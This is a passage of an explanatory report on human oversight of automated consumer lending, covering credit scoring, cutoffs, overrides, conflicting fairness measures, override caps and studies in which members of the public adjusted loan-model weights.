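# Human oversight of automated lending: what non-experts can and cannot guarantee

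## How automated lending works and where people come in

Automated lending is the use of statistical models or fixed rules to decide who receives a loan, how large it is and what it costs. A computer can assess an application in seconds and applies the same criteria to every applicant. Employees still decide unclear applications, sometimes override the computed result on clear ones, and set the rules under which the system runs. An arrangement in which a person can change an automated decision before or after it takes effect is usually called *human in the loop*.

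Most of these people are non-experts in the sense that they have no training in machine learning, the methods by which a computer derives a model from records of past cases. Both a loan officer with twenty years in the job and a member of the public who has never seen a loan file can be non-experts in this sense.

### From application to decision

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks handle consumer loan applications, drawing on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The applicant fills in a form online or at a branch. The bank adds its own data, such as income, spending and account history, and gets a credit score from a credit bureau, usually Schufa, based on items like missed payments and current loans. The bank's system combines all this into a recommendation, which is the model's output for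 one application, and displays it to staff as a traffic light. Green is a recommendation to approve, red is a recommendation to reject, and yellow means the file goes to a risk analyst.

A recommendation of this kind usually rests on an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. According to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), a study by the German financial supervisor, lenders typically compute it with logistic regression, an old and fairly transparent method:

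p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated chance of repayment, each x is one item of applicant data, and each w is a feature weight, which sets how strongly that item raises or lowers the result. Income might carry a positive weight and missed payments a negative one. The bank staff whom Züger and colleagues interviewed instead described simple if-then rules with no machine learning. Both descriptions can be true of the same loan, since a bank may apply fixed rules to a score that a statistical model produced elsewhere. More complex models often predict better, but researchers at the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE point out that such a model's score for a particular applicant is hard to explain to a human decision maker.

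Many scores only rank applicants. To turn a score into a probability, the lender has to check how borrowers with that score behaved. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), part of a manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, gives an example. A credit bureau's chart implies that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will become bad accounts, but the bank finds 5 in 20 do. A bank that relied on the uncorrected chart would take on far more risk than its managers intended.

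The lender approves applications with estimates at or above the cutoff and denies those below it. Managers choose the cutoff by weighing the revenue from additional approvals against the cost of additional bad loans. Some banks also define a band of scores around the cutoff and send every application in that band to a person. For example, a lender might automatically approve applicants with an estimated repayment chance of 95% or more, automatically deny those below 88%, and send everyone in between, such as an applicant at 91%, to a person.

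The amount of work this leaves for people varies widely. Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace for banks, reported that 91% of the loans it enabled in the third quarter of 2025 required no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. The figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many rejected applications a person reviewed. In Germany, BaFin found that some banks had fully automated instalment loans but none had fully automated building loans, for which employees must verify the data and the value of the collateral. Corporate loans above a threshold that each bank sets require a second vote and staff involvement.

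### Where people act

The file at 91% goes to a reviewer, the person who decides on an application after seeing the model's recommendation, or who re-examines a decision. At German banks this is the risk analyst. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a report for practitioners, describes analysts who typically decide one or two cases a day. They see the automated rating along with everything else the bank holds on the customer, and they appear to have wide freedom to ignore the rating. The front-desk adviser who took the application can add an opinion, but it does not bind the analyst. Newer software changes what the reviewer sees. *CredWise* (2026), for example, is a design for an AI-agent system that combines a prediction, an explanation, policy documents and financial analysis, and leaves the lending decision to a person.

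On clear cases, green or red, the German front-desk staff have in effect no discretion. They can look up the underlying score but seldom do. People do still depart from recommendations, and such a decision is called an override. In an upward override, a person approves an application that was recommended for denial; in a downward override, a person denies one that was recommended for approval. American examiners call these "low-side" and "high-side" overrides, respectively. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) distinguishes three common reasons for overrides: the lender has learned something that the score leaves out, management has a special rule for certain applications, or someone has trusted their own judgment over the model.

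Lenders measure upward overrides as a share of the applicants below the cutoff. If 1,000 people fall below it and staff approve 50 of them, the rate is 5%. The FDIC regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cutoff. *Overrides and Second Review Process*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection on mortgage scoring, raises a related concern that subjective exceptions can undo the benefit of a score if that benefit is treating everyone by the same standard.

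People can exercise judgment at a third point, after a denial. At the German banks, a red light is normally final. Züger and colleagues found that someone at a higher level looks again only when front-desk staff identify an exceptional case or the customer expressly asks. So even where the law grants a right to human review, much depends on whether the applicant knows to ask and can say what the system missed.

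All of this concerns one application at a time. Other people choose the cutoff, the feature weights and any limits on unequal treatment, which apply to every application. In the German interviews, management sets the rules and IT staff build them into the system. Banks that use an outside provider can keep part of this role; Upstart states that its partner lenders retain control over credit policy and risk appetite. For large US banks, the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to assess a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. Business managers have a smaller role, in which they may question the methods or assumptions, particularly when results surprise them. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it offers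 little direct help with systems built like *CredWise*.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives these kinds of involvement separate names, using "human-in-command" for authority over a system's objectives, "human-in-the-loop" for intervention in its decisions, and "human-on-the-loop" for monitoring a system that otherwise runs alone. Züger and colleagues prefer one broad term, arguing that people who design or revise a lending system can affect the quality of its decisions as much as those who handle individual files. The broad term suits lending better, as long as it doesn't obscure the difference between judging a file and choosing a setting. A mistaken weight affects everyone who applies, not just one applicant as a mistaken override does.

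### What loan officers and the public know

Loan officers know how borrowers get into difficulty and which documents deserve a second look, but they may misunderstand the model. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Berlin institute that ran the German interviews, reports that some employees were unsure whether their bank used fixed rules or AI. Staff who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of rules.

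Members of the public, who may know neither lending nor machine learning, enter the research mainly as potential applicants. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lay stakeholders" for people who are affected by an AI system's results and have no AI expertise. They can have informed views on which treatment would be unfair to them, but they should not be expected to spot an implausible balance sheet. Evidence about one group should therefore be applied to the other only with caution.

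A loan officer can mainly add soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is not in the model's data, such as what they learn from a conversation or know of a local reputation. One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. The same adviser described soft information working against a customer, when a colleague in the credit department refused a sound business because the bank had once suffered a default in that sector, even though a single default is weak evidence about the next borrower.

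It is also unclear how much experienced lenders add that a model could not. *Managers versus Machines*, a 2022 paper on credit ratings, found that managers' final ratings deviated substantially from the scorecard's, partly because of qualitative factors such as the quality of the borrower's management. Fairly simple machine-learning algorithms could nevertheless reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. Most of their judgment evidently followed a regular pattern, though this doesn't show whether the pattern was a good one.

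Reviewers can misuse a recommendation in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a recommendation when other available information should have led them to reject it, as when an analyst approves a green file despite a payslip that contradicts the income on the form. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a recommendation even when following it would give better results. HIIG warns that weak technical knowledge can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or to doubt them too much.

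### Measuring fairness

Anyone who sets a limit on unequal treatment first needs a fairness measure, a formula that compares how a model treats groups or similar individuals. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed measures, and more than 20 are in wide use. An invented example with two groups of 100 applicants each is enough to explain the common ones.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, denied | Would default, approved | Would default, denied | Total approved |
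|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| B | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 56 |

The approval-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the higher rate. Here it is 56% / 80% = 0.70. The measure is also called disparate impact or the demographic parity ratio. It does not account for whether the applicants would have repaid.

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay be approved at the same rate in each group. That rate is 72/80, or 90%, in group A and 48/60, or 80%, in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points.

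The average odds difference also counts applicants who would default. Among them, the lender approves 8 of 20 in group A (40%) and 8 of 40 in group B (20%). Subtracting A's rates from B's gives −10 points for applicants who would repay and −20 points for those who would default, for an average of (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15 points. Zero is the ideal value, but it can mislead because a 10-point advantage on one rate and a 10-point disadvantage on the other also average to zero.

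A fairness limit is the largest gap, or the lowest ratio, between groups that someone declares acceptable. Luo and colleagues report two customary limits, a ratio of at least 0.8 and a difference of at most 10%. If 10% means 10 percentage points, the decisions in the table meet the second limit on equal opportunity but not on average odds difference. Their approval-rate ratio is also below 0.8. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether decisions pass before anyone discusses the limit. Improving a model on one measure can also make it worse on another.

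A bank can observe repayment only on loans it grants, as Züger and colleagues point out in discussing how banks learn from errors. The table's two columns of denied applicants therefore have to come from estimates or from historical data with known outcomes. The approval-rate ratio can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid, so it is much easier to check in practice.

Two further measures concern individuals and cannot be calculated from group totals. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's result stay the same if a protected characteristic is changed, meaning an attribute such as sex, race or age on which the law forbids discrimination. In the simple version that Luo and colleagues describe, all other data stay fixed. A model that never uses sex passes that test automatically, even if it relies on income and income differs between men and women. BaFin notes that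 lenders cannot entirely remove such correlations. Stricter versions therefore also adjust the data that the characteristic would have influenced.

A lending model is consistent if it gives similar results to applicants with similar files. A common measure compares each applicant's result with the average result of the most similar applicants, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. If a model approves one applicant and four of the five most similar to her, her result differs from their average by 0.2. The model's consistency is 1 minus the mean of these differences across all applicants. The measure's weakness is that someone must decide which applicants count as similar, such as whether two people with equal incomes but different job histories are alike, and there is no generally accepted method for doing so.

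### What a guarantee would require

Rules that call for a human in the loop tend to assume that the person makes decisions more correct and more ethical. Züger and colleagues criticise this assumption because it neglects whether the person can intervene meaningfully. The HIIG summary ends with a section headed "Human expertise as a guarantee of fair decisions", but according to its text, the benefit depends on understanding and controlling the factors that influence staff.

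A guarantee is a property of the outcome that holds whatever the reviewer does. Software that blocks every loan above a fixed amount guarantees that no such loan is issued. A rule that a person must open each file before a denial takes effect guarantees only that someone opens it. A reviewer who catches most errors on an ordinary day may be well worth employing, but that benefit is an average and can disappear when the caseload grows or a less careful colleague takes over.

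Each task raises a question. The first is whether non-experts who judge single applications can catch bad recommendations without overturning too many good ones. The second is whether they can choose settings (weights, fairness measures and limits) that make lending more accurate or fairer for all applicants.

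## What the arithmetic allows: cutoffs, fairness measures and overrides

Part of the answer to both questions is arithmetic, which applies to experts and non-experts alike. It limits which fairness measures a lender can satisfy together and shows how good a reviewer must be to remove more errors than they add. The worked examples use invented numbers, except where a study is named as the source.

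### The cutoff that maximises profit

A lender gains when a borrower repays and loses when a borrower defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, the average result of a loan is

expected profit = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, use this formula to model a bank. The loan is worth making when the result is above zero, which happens when p exceeds

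cutoff = loss / (loss + gain)

If a default costs 40 and a repaid loan earns 10, the cutoff is a repayment probability of 40/50, or 0.8. An applicant with a 91% chance of repaying earns the lender 9.1 − 3.6 = 5.5 on average, while an applicant at 75% loses it 2.5. If the gain from a repaid loan rises to 20, the cutoff falls to 40/60, or 0.67, and the applicant at 75% now earns the lender 5. Cutoffs are high in lending because a default costs far more than turning away a good customer. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) builds this imbalance into the training of its credit model.

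A manager who sets the risk-appetite cutoff at c acts as if each default loses c/(1 − c) times what a good loan earns. At 0.88 the implied multiple is about 7, and at 0.95 it is 19. Moving a slider from 0.88 to 0.95 therefore more than doubles the implied loss from a default, though it may look like a little extra caution to the person moving it. A lender could display the multiple next to the slider, and managers could understand it without training in machine learning.

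The formula works only if p is accurate. In the FDIC's example, 5 in 20 customers went bad instead of the expected 1 in 20. A lender that loses 40 on each bad customer and gains 10 on each good one would expect to earn an average of 7.5 per customer but would actually lose 2.5. The gain and p may also be linked, since a higher interest rate earns more from those who repay but makes repayment harder.

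### Why fairness measures conflict

The cutoff formula does not include group membership, so a lender that only maximises profit applies one cutoff to everyone. If repayment chances differ between groups, approval rates will usually differ too. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, with 800 good payers (applicants who would repay) in group A and 600 in group B. The lender approves 90% of the good payers in each group, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay.

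| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers | 800 | 600 |
| Good payers approved | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Defaulters | 200 | 400 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 (40%) | 60 (15%) |
| All approved | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 90% |

These decisions satisfy equal opportunity exactly, and approved applicants are equally likely to default in both groups. But the approval-rate ratio is 60/80 = 0.75, below the common limit of 0.8. A future defaulter is far more likely to get a loan in group A than in group B, so the average odds difference is −12.5 points.

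The lender did not choose the 40% and the 15%. They follow from an equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out for scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In lending terms it is

share of defaulters approved = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × share of good payers approved

where b is the share of good payers in the group, also called the base rate, and v is the share of approved applicants who repay. Group A gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 and group B gives 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15. If v and the approval of good payers are the same in both groups, a difference in b must show up as a difference in how defaulters fare.

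Chouldechova was examining a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. The company that sold it replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable rating had to produce unequal error rates.

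Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express a probability. They asked for three properties: a score should mean the same repayment chance in each group (calibration), good payers should have the same average score in each group, and so should defaulters. A few lines of algebra show the problem. Let x be the average score of good payers and y that of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its share of good payers, so

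b·x + (1 − b)·y = b, and therefore y = b/(1 − b) × (1 − x)

For group A this gives y = 4(1 − x), and for group B y = 1.5(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the model predicts every applicant perfectly. The conflict also disappears if the two groups have the same share of good payers. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions of the three properties require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares of good payers. The result also applies when people assign the scores, so replacing the model with loan officers would not remove the conflict.

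A lender can still decide which measure to satisfy, and the example shows the consequences of each choice. To approve 80% of group B, it must make 800 loans in a group with only 600 good payers. Even with a perfect model, it would lend to 200 defaulters and lose 2,000 overall on the group's loans (600 × 10 − 200 × 40). If it instead cuts group A's approval rate to 60%, it must refuse at least 200 good payers there.

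Under a limit of 0.8, Group B needs only 640 approvals, 40 more than it has. If these 40 applicants are just below the cutoff, approving each one costs the lender almost nothing. If the lender picks them at random from the 400 it denied, about 34 will default and the total cost is 1,300. The cost of a fairness limit therefore depends heavily on how well the model ranks people near the cutoff.

Separate cutoffs for each group can equalise error rates, but the people approved in each group then differ in how likely they are to have the predicted property. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a computed example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the calibrated score wrongly selects 26.7% of the people in the first group who lack the property, and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its error rate to 26.9%.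 By Chouldechova's equation, this also reduces the share of people selected in the second group who have the property from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% in the first group. Liu and colleagues note that group-specific cutoffs may face legal challenges.

Error rates can change without anyone being treated differently, a weakness that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains with an example about bail. In lending, if another 100 people from group B apply, all of them certain to default, and the lender refuses them all, the share of group B's defaulters who are approved drops from 60/400 (15%) to 60/500 (12%). The gap with group A widens, though every earlier applicant has the same result as before. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) similarly distinguishes disparity, which is a difference in the numbers, from discrimination, which takes a judgement about norms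 and context to identify. Non-experts can contribute to that judgement, so it matters which measures the public prefers, but incompatible measures cannot all be satisfied, whatever the public prefers.

### Loans that harm the people they were meant to help

Approving more applicants from a disadvantaged group can harm the group if too many of them default. In a model by Liu and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The borrower's own break-even point is therefore a repayment chance of 150/(150 + 75), or about 67%. On average, a loan raises the score by 7.5 points when the repayment chance is 70% and lowers it by 15 when the chance is 60%.

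If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, and only maximises profit, it will lend only to applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8. Loans begin to hurt borrowers on average when that probability falls below 0.67, and a rule requiring equal approval rates can push the bank's cutoff below that point. The bank will satisfy such a rule in the cheapest way available, and if the disadvantaged group is small, making extra loans there costs less than turning away profitable customers in the large group.

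The researchers ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with data on how often black and white borrowers at each score defaulted. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. At ten times, they did not, because the bank was then so strict that even the raised approval rate stayed out of the harmful range. Equal opportunity caused no such decline in either case. But the paper also proves that equal opportunity can do harm under other conditions, and can even lead a bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule.

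How far this carries over to a real lender depends on whether its scores are accurate. If they understate how reliably a disadvantaged group repays, a profit-maximising bank lends the group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. The model also counts no direct harm from a refusal, so it leaves out what good payers lose when a bank turns them down, and it follows scores for only one round of lending. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites later theoretical work in which loan demand and the pool of applicants change over time. There too, a fixed fairness rule can have unintended effects on who gains in the long run.

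The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* compared applicants from low- and moderate-income areas with other applicants. It also found that fairness goals made access to credit more equal but increased defaults among the borrowers they were meant to help. The Philadelphia Fed explains that a default can lead to aggressive debt collection, court action and trouble getting credit later.

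Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the lending policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, within a fixed limit on lost profit. The lender would have to predict how a loan will affect a borrower, which is harder than counting approvals. But a non-expert can state the trade-off in ordinary terms, as the amount of profit the lender will give up to help the group.

### What a fairness adjustment costs in accuracy

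Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured this trade-off on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which defaulted within twelve months. The study reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

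| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training, so that good and bad outcomes are equally common across groups. It lifted the ratio above 0.8 and lowered AUC by 0.011, which means the adjusted model correctly ranks about one fewer of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one good payer. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's internal workings, and penalises the first model when the prediction is right. A third method reassigned cases near the neural network's cutoff and raised the network's ratio from 0.58 to 0.81. Before any adjustment, the most accurate model was also the least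 equal, so a lender that chooses on accuracy alone may worsen the disparity.

Alcarva lists several limits. The data come from one lender, and the methods may behave differently in live use. The groups are also approximations based on postcode clusters and the likely origin of surnames, so the ratios describe those proxies rather than actual ethnicity.

The study's figures have more serious problems. The 5.7-point gap in approval rates and the ratio of 0.67 together imply approval rates of only about 12% and 17%. The study defines approval as a prediction that the applicant will repay, and it reports that 78.5% of predictions were correct. But with so few approvals and a default rate of 15.2%, at most about a third of predictions could be correct. The Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, is 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 from predicting a 15.2% default risk for everyone.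 The paper also states that group membership was not an input to the model, yet lists a coefficient for it. These inconsistencies make the study weak evidence of exactly how much a lender loses by adjusting a model, but it still illustrates how lenders might make an adjustment and what they would need to measure.

Other results suggest that the loss of accuracy varies too much for a single figure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compared ways of adjusting the outputs of finished models in eight settings. On one dataset, adjustment cut the gap in approval rates by 96 to 97% for each of three models. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points with gradient boosting and 14.8 with logistic regression, but only 1.0 with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The paper doesn't report the change in accuracy for its data from the US platform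 Lending Club, because the software recorded AUC there instead.

Better prediction can ease the trade-off between fairness and performance. The Philadelphia Fed found that more advanced models alone did not close the gap in access, but that combining them with a fairness goal could improve both fairness and profit. Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* describes a method that sets separate cutoffs according to how complete an applicant's credit history is. One version improved fairness between these groups while maintaining or improving overall performance. These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues. A lender can often improve on one fairness measure while giving up little, particularly if its current cutoffs are poor, but it still can't satisfy all the fairness measures at once.

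*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, however, cites a model in which requiring equal outcomes leaves everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms then have less reason to invest in accuracy. A before-and-after comparison of a finished model, such as Alcarva's, would not detect this effect.

### When reviewing denials pays

Reviewing denials can add more errors than it corrects, even when the reviewer is four times as likely to reverse a wrong denial as a correct one. Suppose a lender denies 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would have repaid. A reviewer reverses 40% of these 100 wrong denials, which corrects 40 errors and leaves 60. The reviewer also reverses 10% of the 900 correct denials, which adds 90 errors and raises the total from the original 100 to 150.

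A review reduces the number of errors only if

(share of wrong denials reversed) / (share of right denials reversed) > right denials / wrong denials

The right-hand side is 9 here, so a reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong denials must reverse fewer than 4.4% of the correct ones.

The requirement is stricter when measured in money. With a gain of 10 per repaid loan and a loss of 40 per default, the 40 good reversals earn 400 and the 90 bad ones cost 3,600. To break even, four of every five reversed applicants must repay, the same 0.8 cutoff as before. In the example, only 40 of 130 do. A reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong denials could reverse only about 1.1% of the right ones without losing money, not counting the reviewer's salary.

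The profit from review depends heavily on which files the reviewer sees. Suppose the 1,000 denied applicants all had estimated repayment chances just below the cutoff, so that 750 of them would have repaid. The same reviewer would reverse 300 denials of good payers and 25 of defaulters, for a profit of 2,000. With these reversal rates, review makes money whenever more than half of the denied applicants reviewed would have repaid. This is a good argument for having people review applications near the cutoff, as some banks do. But borderline files may be harder to tell apart, and the reviewer's 40% and 10% reversal rates may not hold for them.

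*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and interprets them. A more lenient reviewer will reverse more wrong denials, but also more right ones. To reverse more wrong denials and fewer right ones, a reviewer needs better cues, such as soft information or a document that contradicts the file. If the reviewer sees only what the model has already used, there is less reason to expect an improvement.

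Downward overrides give a different result. If 100 of 1,000 approved applicants will default, and a reviewer refuses 40% of the defaulters and 10% of the good payers, errors again rise from 100 to 150. But the lender avoids 1,600 in losses and gives up 900 in gains, so it is 700 better off, while 90 people who would have repaid lose their loans. A lender that judges reviewers by profit will therefore tend to reward refusals, although the same work looks worse when measured by total errors or by the number of good payers refused.

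### What overrides do to a fair model

Overrides also change how groups compare. For each group, with every term a percentage of its applicants,

final approval rate = model's approval rate + upward overrides − downward overrides

If the model approves 60% of both groups, its approval-rate ratio is 1. If reviewers then override the model to approve another 10% of group A and refuse 10% of group B, the approval rates become 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. A test of the model alone would still show a ratio of 1.

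This can happen without anyone intending it. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) analyses what happens when people follow a model for some cases and not others. Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 70% of good payers in group A and 50% in group B, and a new model would approve 80% in both. If the officer follows the model for group A but relies on personal judgment for group B, the approval rates for good payers become 80% and 50%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, even though the model itself satisfies equal opportunity.

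A model that approved 60% of good payers in both groups could not widen the gap in this example. If the officer followed it for only one group, the gap would be 10 points, and if the officer ignored it, the gap would stay at 20. Ge and colleagues proved that, to guarantee this in general, a model must be at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as the officer was, and no more favourable to the advantaged group, for every type of applicant. Its own gap must also be no larger than the officer's. This guarantees only that the gap will not be wider than it was before the model arrived. It also requires knowing how the officer used to decide, and it can rule out every model that is both fair on its own and more accurate than the officer. No design of the recommendations can guarantee a fair outcome if an unfair officer is free to ignore them.

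Hiding protected characteristics from the model does not solve this either. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) shows that hiding them can reduce disparities when the model decides alone, but can fail to reduce them or even increase them when a person with biased beliefs makes the final decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that, in practice, most lender overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

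A cap on overrides limits the disparity between groups even if every reviewer is biased, careless or badly trained. Suppose the lender's software allows overrides for at most 5% of each group's applicants. If both groups start with a 60% approval rate, the worst possible result is 65% and 55%, a ratio of 0.85. Without a cap, instructing the same reviewers to be fair would not guarantee that the ratio stays above 0.8.

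The lower the approval rate, the lower the cap on overrides has to be. If the model approves a share r of both groups, a cap of k can push the ratio of their approval rates down to (r − k)/(r + k), which is at least 0.8 only if k is no more than r/9. For an approval rate of 60%, the largest safe cap is about 6.7%. For a lender that approves only 20%, it is about 2.2%, and a 5% cap could produce rates of 25% and 15%, a ratio of 0.6. If the model's own ratio is already at the 0.8 limit, no cap above zero is safe. For example, a 5% cap could change approval rates of 80% and 64% to 85% and 59%, a ratio of 0.69.

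The cap must also apply to each group separately. If a lender with 2,000 applicants limits overrides to 5% of the total, reviewers can make 100 overrides, all of which could fall on a minority group of 200 people. To apply separate caps, the lender must know each applicant's group. Where it has to guess, as Alcarva did from surnames and postcodes, the guarantee covers the guessed groups. The cap also differs from the American examiners' override rate, which is a percentage of only the applicants below the cutoff. If the model denies 40% of applicants, an override rate of 5% is 2% of all applicants.

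A cap that protects one fairness measure may not protect another. In the example with 800 good payers in group A and 600 in group B, the lender approves 90% of the good payers in both groups. With a 5% cap, reviewers could approve 50 more good payers in group A and refuse 50 in group B. Approvals would then be 770 of 800 in group A (96%) and 490 of 600 in group B (82%), a gap of almost 15 points. To keep the gap in equal opportunity within 10 points whatever the reviewers do, the lender would have to lower the cap to about 3.4%, giving reviewers fewer chances to correct mistakes.

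## Studies in which the public adjusted a loan model

A cap on overrides can keep reviewers from making a fair model's decisions unfair, but a model that itself treats groups unequally has to be changed. In three experiments, members of the public tried to make such changes by marking loan decisions as unfair and adjusting feature weights. Combining everyone's changes raised the approval-rate ratio for foreigners from 0.718 to 0.814 in one experiment, but lowered the ratio for gender from 0.85 to 0.78 in another.

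### A model that loan applicants could correct

The experiments build on explanatory debugging, a method described by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). The software shows the user the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects them. The study found that this increased people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them fix its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as with a traditional system.

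In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues applied the method to fairness, which is harder because people can disagree about whether a decision was fair. They designed the interface with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had applied for loans. It listed 300 applications with the model's decision and confidence for each. Clicking on an application showed the applicant's data, with a bar for the weight of each item. Participants could mark the decision as fair or unfair, compare it with similar cases, and drag the bars to suggest different weights for that application.

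A financial company supplied 1,000 past loan decisions. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 700 of them, using 26 items of data, and showed participants its results for the other 300. The approval-rate ratio for foreigners was 0.854 in the company's own decisions and 0.718 in the model's, although nobody had deliberately built in a bias.

The model was weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on approvals and refusals) of 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The data recorded which applications the company had approved, not which borrowers repaid, so accuracy here means agreement with the company's decisions. The experiment can therefore show how people's changes affected approval rates, but not whether they led to better loans.

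The 388 participants, mostly Europeans, were paid £3.50 each and spent 20 minutes with the interface. The researchers had excluded another 155 people who rushed, did not use the interface or left questionnaires incomplete. Most participants had some technical background. 27% had only programming experience, 32% had only some knowledge of AI, machine learning or statistics, and 19% had both. About half were therefore familiar with the kind of method they were correcting, so the results may overstate how well people without that knowledge would do.

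### What people marked as unfair

The average participant marked 28 decisions as fair and 7 as unfair. Of the unfairness marks, 57.6% were for approved citizens, 20.1% for refused citizens, 14.4% for refused foreigners and 7.9% for approved foreigners.

The model refused foreigners too often, and Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to notice. Participants called decisions on foreigners' applications unfair 24% of the time on average, compared with 16% for citizens' applications. But about two thirds of all "unfair" marks were given to approvals, not refusals. Some participants may have thought the model was too generous to citizens. Others were probably judging whether the applicant could afford the loan, which was the criterion participants mentioned most often.

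If a lender acted on such marks, the ratio could rise without any more foreigners getting loans. Suppose the lender approves 80% of citizens and 57.4% of foreigners, a ratio of 0.718. If it then approves only 70.5% of citizens, the ratio rises to 0.814. The study's results include the ratio but not the two approval rates, so they don't show whether more foreigners or fewer citizens were approved.

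### What the changed weights did

Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights, for an average of 3.7 applications each. For each application, the researchers averaged the weights that participants had proposed and recalculated the decision. Applications that nobody had adjusted kept the original weights. This raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the common threshold of 0.8.

A lender could not use this result as it stands, because the averaged weights are specific to each application. Two applicants with identical data could get different decisions, and a new applicant would have no adjusted weights. Each decision also drew on few people. The 230 participants adjusted an average of 3.7 applications each, so if their work was spread evenly, fewer than three people adjusted each of the 300 applications.

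The researchers also built a separate model for each of the 230 people, applying that person's average weights to all applications. The ratio rose in 115 of these models, to an average of 0.91, and fell in the other 115, to an average of 0.63. A lender that let one of these people, chosen at random, set the weights would have had an even chance of making the model less equal.

The gains were larger than the losses, about 0.19 against 0.09, so the average ratio over all 230 models was 0.77, better than the original model's but still below 0.8. The improved ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some of these models probably approved foreigners more often than citizens.

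### How other data carry a group difference

One might expect the people who improved the ratio to have reduced the weight on nationality. The two halves did not differ significantly on that weight. They differed on other items, and the arithmetic of a logistic regression explains how this can matter. Before the model converts a score into a probability, the score is a sum of weighted items, so

gap between the groups' average scores = sum over all items of weight × (citizens' average − foreigners' average)

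An invented model with three items shows the effect.

| Item | Weight | Citizens' average minus foreigners' | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen (yes = 1, no = 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Years with the bank | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Credit risk level | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

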